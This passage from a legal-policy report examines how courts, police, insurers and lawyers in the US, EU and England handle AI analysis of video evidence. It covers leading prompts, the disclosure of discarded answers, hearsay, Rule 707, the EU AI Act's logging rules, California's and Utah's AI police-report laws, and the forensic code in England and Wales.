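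The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to publish the redraft yet. Proskauer attributes that decision to the Standing Committee's meeting on 3 and 4 June, but Furman's report to that meeting shows that his committee had already made it. Technology experts were to examine the draft in the autumn. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, which had opposed the published version, describes an October symposium on whether the courts need the rule.

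Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Capra had calculated that a version published in 2026 would take effect in December 2028. On the same schedule, one published in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029.

### Bellin's hearsay proposal

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would instead close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming *Harvard Law Review* article. Hearsay is roughly a statement made out of court and offered to prove that it is true, and the rules define it as a statement by a person. If a police officer tried to testify that a neighbour had concluded the defendant was the perpetrator, the defence would object to hearsay. Bellin points out that no rule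 squarely stops the officer from testifying that ChatGPT reached the same conclusion.

Many AI statements would still be admissible because hearsay law has many exceptions, which Bellin considers surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. His abstract gives no examples, but the existing exceptions suggest how this might work. A warehouse's automatic stock log might qualify as a business record, which a judge can reject if the circumstances look untrustworthy. A chatbot's answer to a detective's leading question would fit none of the usual exceptions. The prosecution would have to use the residual exception, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and these would be hard to show if the prompt had been lost.

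The committee had taken the opposite view of hearsay five months before Solum's post. Furman's report says that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin could answer that the inability to cross-examine is a reason to keep the statement out, since courts still apply the hearsay rule when a human speaker is unavailable.

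His proposal has a more practical weakness, which is that hearsay law restricts only statements offered to prove that they are true. Prosecutors often ask an officer why she went to a particular address, and a judge may let her answer that she had received information, on the theory that this only explains her actions. "The software flagged him, so we went to his flat" could reach the jury the same way. Experts may also base their opinions on hearsay, so courts would still need Rule 702 to screen their testimony.

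Either approach would improve on the current situation. Rule 707 focuses on how well the system performs, which suits face-matching software that thousands of officers use in the same way. The hearsay approach would focus on the circumstances of a particular statement, which suits chatbots because those circumstances vary more than the software does.

### Getting the prompts and the discarded answers

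A defence lawyer can't challenge a detective's leading prompt to an AI system without seeing it. Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure entitles defendants to the results of examinations and tests that prosecutors plan to use or that matter to the defence. The stronger argument is that the prompt is part of the test, since nobody can interpret the result without it. But prosecutors could argue that prompts are a detective's working notes, because the rule also protects internal documents that government agents write while investigating from disclosure.

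*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) gives defendants a constitutional right to important evidence in their favour, and later decisions extend it to evidence that only the police hold. If the software answered "a phone" three times before it answered "a knife", the first three answers seem to qualify. But *Brady* helps the defendant only if somebody saved those answers. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence doesn't violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith, which would be hard to prove if the tool deletes drafts automatically. Prosecutors could add that the clip still exists and the defence can ask the software the question again, but that is a fair answer only if the same version of the model is still available.

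A New Jersey appeals court considered a similar request involving face recognition in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Police investigating a robbery had sent a surveillance image to New York detectives, whose software returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. His lawyers asked for the software's error rates, the full list of candidates, and every edited copy of the image that the detectives had searched with. The court ruled that he was entitled to the material because it bore directly on whether the search was reliable. Editing an image can change the results of a face search, much as rewording a question can change a vision-language model's answer, so the reasoning should extend to prompts, though the ruling binds only courts in New Jersey.

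Vendors may object that their standing instructions are trade secrets. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and the computer scientist Maura Grossman recommend that courts order disclosure under a protective order, which forbids the other side from sharing the material. They think a party that wants to use AI evidence can't refuse to let its opponent examine it. The New York City Bar wants to amend the disclosure rules to cover AI expressly. Capra thinks the current rules on tests and reports are broad enough.

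### Cross-examining a machine

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court applied that right to an absent drug analyst whose findings the prosecution had presented through a substitute expert. Courts generally don't treat machine output as a witness's statement. A police analyst who writes a formal report that the man drew a knife will probably have to testify, but the Constitution probably doesn't require anyone to testify when software writes the same sentence.

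In its note to the redraft, the committee suggests some substitutes, such as letting the defence call its own expert or show that the system gave inconsistent answers, as a lawyer would with a witness. A discarded answer of "a phone" would work well for this. The committee also recommends telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That is sensible but may not help much, since a similar instruction did little for Dror's fingerprint examiners.

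A lawyer could also question the model in court, and the law professor Andrea Roth notes that many AI systems can already answer questions about their output. But lawyers cross-examine with leading questions, so if the model retracted a finding in court, that would mostly show how easily such questions sway it. The jury would learn more from repeated runs that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

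The detective is the most useful person to cross-examine. She knows what she typed into the AI tool, how many times she asked and what she believed at the time. If the prosecution calls another officer instead, the defence may have to summon her itself.

### England and Wales

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From 1984 the law required the prosecution to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, which restored the older common-law presumption. The Post Office then won hundreds of convictions of sub-postmasters using figures from its faulty Horizon accounting system, while the defendants had no access to the records that would have revealed the faults. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption.

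The presumption doesn't deal well with leading questions. If a model describes a knife that wasn't there because the question mentioned one, it hasn't malfunctioned, so a defendant who shows that the model was steered hasn't shown a malfunction. Section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 may be more useful. If the accuracy of a machine's statement depends on information that a person supplied, the court can't admit the statement as evidence of the fact stated unless that information is proved accurate. A defence lawyer could argue that "When does he draw the knife?" supplies such information, and that the prosecution must prove there was a knife before it can use the answer. A court might not accept this argument, because the section's drafters presumably had in mind figures that someone types into a program.

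When an expert presents the analysis, English judges also consider its scientific basis. The Criminal Practice Directions list factors to weigh, including whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty in the method. An expert who asked the AI a leading question but quoted its error rate on neutral questions would have trouble on this point too.

### Cases that never reach a trial

These rules protect a defendant only at trial. The federal evidence rules don't apply when a judge issues a search or arrest warrant, so the software's result can justify an arrest without a *Daubert* hearing. The criminal cases against Lipps, Gatlin and Dillon all ended before a jury could hear about the software.

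Most American convictions come from guilty pleas. A defendant whose lawyer has seen only the sentence about the knife may accept a deal without learning what the detective asked to get it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) that, before a plea, prosecutors don't have to disclose material that only undermines a witness, and they could treat a record of leading questions as that kind of material.

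Gatlin is now suing over his arrest, and in *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025) a federal court let him proceed with his claim that the St. Louis police had failed to train their officers. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules notes that the officers had no training in the software, and that the database consisted largely of people of colour who had received traffic tickets. The court decided only whether his complaint stated a valid claim, not whether a jury could have heard the match.

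## What police, insurers and litigators are required to do

If the stabbing case ends in a guilty plea, no judge will consider how the detective questioned the software, so the rules that apply during her investigation will matter more than the rules of evidence. Several require police to disclose that they used AI or to keep part of what it wrote, but hardly any address how an officer words a question. Insurers have few duties specific to AI, and lawyers can often keep their prompts secret.

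### Police in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*, including AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence when they investigate or prosecute crimes. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in late June. As first published, the Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line.

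Whether the detective's tool belongs to this class depends on how she uses it. If she asks whether the footage supports a witness's account, the model is evaluating the reliability of evidence. If she only searches for men in grey hoodies, a vendor could argue that the tool does a preparatory task, which the Act exempts unless the system profiles people. Many products accept both kinds of query in the same search box.

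Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the police must keep those logs for at least six months. That is a short time for evidence, although other laws may require police to keep the logs longer. The developer must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

The Act has more specific logging rules for searches that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. The log must include the input data for every search that led to a match. If an officer crops and brightens a blurry still five times and only the fifth version returns a match, the Act requires the log to include the fifth image but doesn't specifically require the four that failed. Someone reading the log might not learn how many attempts the match took.

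One provision of the Act might cover leading questions. Police who control a system's input data will have to make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act defines input data as the data a system receives and bases its output on, which for a vision-language model seems to include the investigator's question. A defence lawyer could argue that "When does he draw the knife?" is unsuitable input. The duty doesn't apply yet, so no court has had to decide this.

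Outside checks are limited. Developers of most police systems on the high-risk list assess their own products before selling them. A national authority, usually the data protection authority, supervises afterwards. Developers must register police systems in a non-public section of an EU database.

### AI-written reports in California and Utah

California and Utah regulate AI-written police reports rather than AI analysis of evidence. California's *Penal Code section 13663* (Senate Bill 524) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires any police report written wholly or partly by AI to state that fact and name every program used. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the software and which recordings it worked from.

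Keeping the first draft is useful because it can reveal later changes. Suppose an officer's first draft puts a phone in the man's hand. She generates four more and signs the fifth because it puts a knife there. A defence lawyer who obtains the first draft can see the change. But if the officer shouted "knife" during the incident, the first draft may already mention one and match the signed report. The lawyer's best lead is then the audit trail, which points to the recording of the shout. The law doesn't require the department to keep anything the officer dictated or selected before the software started writing.

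The bill originally required departments to keep every draft, but lawmakers reduced this to the first draft (CalMatters, 2025). The introduced version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), also required an audit trail identifying who changed a report. All five drafts would show the defence that the knife appeared only on the fifth attempt, whereas the first and last show only that the report changed.

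The law covers only software that drafts reports from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings, or from an officer's dictation. It probably doesn't cover a detective who asks a search tool about a shop's camera footage and types the answer into her own report. The law also names no inspector and sets no penalty, so departments mostly check themselves until a defence lawyer asks for the records. It provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which is fair to an officer who never agreed with the draft but makes it harder to confront her with a draft that contradicts her testimony.

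The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is broader but less demanding. It applies to police reports and any "other law enforcement record" that generative AI helped to create, which could include a stored AI answer about what a man is holding. Each record must include a disclaimer and a certification that its author read and reviewed it for accuracy. Utah doesn't require police to keep drafts or an audit trail.

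The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish their AI policies, list the safeguards in each tool and state whether officers could switch them off. The bill's examples of safeguards included a minimum amount of human editing and the deliberate errors that some departments have Draft One insert. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records a 28 to 0 vote in the Senate, but the House returned the bill on 6 March without passing it.

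Departments have to turn these laws into instructions for officers. Two weeks before California's law took effect, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department sent its staff a newsletter, *Law Enforcement use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It lists the law's requirements for the disclosure, the signature, the first draft and the audit trail, and reminds deputies that they are responsible for every report they generate. It also says the department expects to add to its policy manual. Deputies who follow the newsletter will label their reports correctly, but it gives no advice on what to say aloud near the microphone, which recordings to select, or what to do if a second draft contradicts the first.

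The Utah State Tax Commission, whose officers also enforce the law, has a policy that defines a prompt as "generally questions, instructions, images, or video" that a user enters. Utah's statutory definition of generative AI doesn't include the term. The policy's wording is helpful because it treats both the question and the footage as input, so an agency that adopted this definition and required staff to keep the input would have to keep the question too.

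### The forensic code in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator is an official with legal powers over forensic work in criminal cases. Version 2 of the Regulator's code of practice, *Forensic science activities* (2025), took effect on 2 October 2025. It recommends a basic form of sequential unmasking, in which a forensic unit maps its procedure, assesses where cognitive bias could arise, and withholds information that isn't task-relevant until the unit has finished any stage the information could influence.

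The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It recommends holding information back but does not require it. It does require specialists from outside forensic science, such as a materials scientist from a glass manufacturer who gives evidence once, to consider how confirmation bias could affect their work and to use suitable strategies to avoid it.

The outside checks are much stronger than in California. Many forensic activities require accreditation from UKAS, the national accreditation body. A unit must tell the Regulator about faulty work that could harm an investigation. The Regulator can investigate, issue compliance notices and ask a court for an injunction.

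Units must also show that a method works before they use it, taking into account who will operate it and in what environment. If detectives will type the questions, the unit has good reason to test the software with the kind of questions they type. The code warns that repeating a failed validation on the same data may tune the method to those data.

However, the code has a large gap. Its section on audio excludes replay and review "as part of an investigation", and a matching list for video work appears to exclude facial recognition searches as well. An analyst who enhances a clip for court has to meet the code, but a detective who asks a model what a man in the clip is holding probably doesn't, even though she is the one with a theory of the case.

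In February, the Digital Forensics Specialist Group (2026), which advises the Regulator, discussed how AI review tools relate to the code. One member worried that companies were offering police large volumes of technology without enough testing. The group noted that the code's exemption for routine extraction from police systems was based on the assumption that checks would take place, but they didn't always. Members agreed that some exemptions might need review. A new version of the code could come in 2027, but the Regulator has not committed to one. The group was told to assume that proposals would have to be ready by the end of 2026.

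Police chiefs see the same boundary weakening. The foreword to the Forensic Capability Network's *National Forensic Strategic Threat and Risk Assessment (ForSTRA) 2026* (2026) calls the line between forensic practice and police investigation "ever more blurred". If a detective's software does what only an imaging specialist could do ten years ago, it is hard to justify a rule that depends on which of them did the analysis.

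### Insurers

Insurance companies use software to assess photographs of damaged cars and to review dashcam and surveillance recordings. A claims handler who suspects fraud might ask the software a leading question such as "When does he lift the heavy box?", and the insurer will pay less if the answer supports the suspicion. In Murrie's experiment, experts leaned towards the side that retained them, and a claims handler has closer ties to the insurer than a hired expert.

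American states regulate insurance, mostly under laws older than AI review software. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which drafts model laws for state regulators, has long treated refusing claims without a reasonable investigation or an accurate explanation as an unfair practice. California's regulations go further, requiring a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A regulator could find that a claims handler who asked the software only accusing questions had not investigated objectively, although the regulations don't mention questions to software.

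The National Association of Insurance Commissioners issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have adopted it. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing AI, including AI that handles claims or detects fraud. The insurer should test its systems for errors and bias, keep records, and examine what it buys from vendors. State regulators can ask to see all of this. But the bulletin mainly explains how existing law applies to AI, and it contains nothing about blinding or the wording of prompts.

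Other AI rules mostly deal with different decisions. New York's 2024 guidance on AI in insurance covers underwriting and pricing, not claims. Colorado's law is broader but addresses unfair discrimination on grounds such as race. The high-risk list in the EU's AI Act includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not deciding whether a driver staged a collision.

California's claim-file rule may do more to preserve records of AI analysis than any of the AI rules. It requires insurers to keep all notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to a claim, in enough detail for an examiner to reconstruct what happened and when. A claim handler's prompts to an AI tool, and the answers the handler discarded, closely resemble work papers. If regulators read the rule that way, a California insurer would have to keep more of an AI analysis than a California police department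 does.

A claimant can learn much less than a regulator. In California, a letter denying a claim must give the factual and legal basis for each reason, so a claimant might read that video showed him lifting a box. But the insurer can leave out anything that could alert him to a fraud investigation, and surveillance is often part of one. He would probably have to sue to get the prompts used to review the video, and the insurer might then try to withhold them by arguing that its staff had prepared them for the lawsuit.

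Courts often let a defendant withhold surveillance video until the claimant has testified, so that the claimant can't fit their testimony to the recording. By the same reasoning, an insurer should have its software describe the video before giving it the claimant's account, but no comparable practice protects claimants from a leading prompt.

European claimants can also use data protection law to request the personal data that a company holds about them, which can include footage and written descriptions of it, subject to exceptions such as legal privilege. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to a decision made entirely by machine is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. An insurer can avoid that duty if a handler really does make the decision.

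From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system named MiDAS to detect fraud, and its experience suggests what can happen when nobody checks a system's findings. When records didn't agree, MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question presupposed that they weren't entitled. If claimants didn't reply in time, the system determined that they had committed fraud, and the state could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount.

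The state later reviewed 22,427 of the findings that MiDAS made without human involvement and found that about 93 percent, or nearly 21,000, were wrong. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. MiDAS followed fixed rules, and its leading questions were put to people rather than to a model, so its error rate can't be applied to video models. The case still shows that a remedy can come years after people have paid.

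*Huskey v. State Farm* shows how little outsiders can see of an insurer's automated claims processing. Black homeowners allege that it subjects them to more scrutiny and delay than white homeowners. In 2023, a federal court in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed, deciding only that the allegations were sufficient. The plaintiffs relied on a survey of about 800 homeowners, presumably because they had no access to the software. A survey of that kind would not reveal a leading question in a single claim.

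### Litigators

Lawyers have professional duties when they use AI, but they don't have to be neutral about their own client's case. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association applied its model rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool's limits, protect clients' confidential information, supervise staff who use it, and check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. State courts and bar authorities enforce the rules that each state has adopted, usually after someone complains. After lawyers submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, some judges began to require disclosure of AI use in filings. Those orders cover filed text and rarely apply to analysis a lawyer runs in her office.

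Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) lists a bill covering attorneys among those awaiting the governor's decision in September. In February, the Academy of Experts published guidance for expert witnesses on using AI. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *New Guidance for Expert Witnesses on AI* (2026) includes bias and the difficulty of validation among the risks.

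Lawyers may not offer evidence they know to be false. Suppose a lawyer hoping to prove there was a knife asks a model about a clip five times and gets "a phone" four times and "a knife" once. She may doubt the "knife" answer, but she doesn't know it is false. A prosecutor in that position has to consider the constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defendant. A defence lawyer who hopes to prove there was a phone, but mostly gets "a knife", usually doesn't have to disclose tests she doesn't plan to use.

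The *work-product* doctrine protects material that a lawyer prepares for litigation. In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court refused to let one side demand the other lawyer's notes of witness interviews, reasoning that lawyers would otherwise avoid writing things down. Protection is strongest for material that reveals a lawyer's opinions or strategy. A lawyer's questions to a video model can reveal both, since they show which facts the lawyer is worried about.

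*Tremblay v. OpenAI* applied work-product protection to AI prompts. Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement had attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to the complaint. OpenAI asked for the lawyers' other prompts and results, including any that had failed to support the claim. A magistrate judge ordered the lawyers to hand these over, but in August 2024 the district judge disagreed. She held that the prompts were the lawyers' opinion work product, so the authors had to disclose only the prompts that produced the results they had used.

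The *Tremblay* ruling protects lawyers' thinking, but it also lets a lawyer ask an AI tool the same question five times and disclose only the answer she likes. The defendant in that case owned the software and could run its own tests, but a person injured in a car crash may have no access to the program that analysed the dashcam recording.

Work-product protection narrows when someone testifies about the protected material. In *United States v. Nobles* (1975), the defence wanted its investigator to testify about his interviews with prosecution witnesses but refused to hand over the relevant part of his report. The trial judge barred the testimony, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. A party that wants its investigator to testify about an AI analysis could likewise have to choose between disclosing the relevant part of the report and losing the testimony.

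In federal civil cases, a retained expert's report must include the facts or data she considered. Her conversations with the lawyer are mostly private, but the other side can learn which facts the lawyer supplied and which of the lawyer's assumptions she relied on, such as "assume the object is a knife." The rules are less clear on whether her own prompts to AI software are data, which she must disclose, or part of a draft report, which is protected. The better view is that prompts about footage are part of her test and therefore data she must disclose.

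Whether a prompt is protected from disclosure also depends on who wrote it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with the chatbot Claude were not protected, partly because his lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Insurers have a stronger claim to protection in civil cases, because the federal rule explicitly covers a party's insurer when it prepares for litigation. Courts usually distinguish this from the ordinary work of deciding a claim, so whether a claimant can see a prompt could depend on when it was written.

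In English civil courts, an expert must state the substance of all material instructions she received. A court will order further disclosure only if it has reason to think her statement is inaccurate or incomplete. Applied to AI-assisted review, this rule would reveal the theory the expert had been told to test, but not the lawyer's whole file.

American lawyers could get much the same result by separating exploration from evidence. A lawyer could question the model privately as much as she liked. If she wanted to rely on a finding, an expert who hadn't seen those exchanges would run a new analysis from a list of questions fixed in advance and disclose every answer. She would still choose whether to commission the analysis, so the other side might never hear of one that went badly, as is already the case with other expert evidence.

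| User | Rule | Record required | Blinding required | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police in the EU | AI Act, from December 2027 for high-risk systems | Automatic logs for at least six months | No | National supervisory authority |
| Police in California | Penal Code section 13663 | First AI draft, the user's identity, and the recordings used | No | None named in the law |
| Police in Utah | 2025 law on generative AI | Disclaimer and the author's certificate, but no drafts | No | None named in the law |
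| Forensic units in England and Wales | Regulator's code | Documented methods and validation | Recommended | Forensic Science Regulator, and UKAS where the code requires accreditation |
| Detectives reviewing footage in England and Wales | Apparently outside the Regulator's code | None under the code | No | None under the code |
| US insurers | State claims rules and, in about half the states, the model AI bulletin | AI programme records; in California, a claim file with notes and work papers | No | State insurance regulator |
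| US litigators | Professional rules, work-product doctrine and disclosure rules | In federal civil cases, the facts or data a retained expert considered | No | Judge, opposing side and bar authorities |
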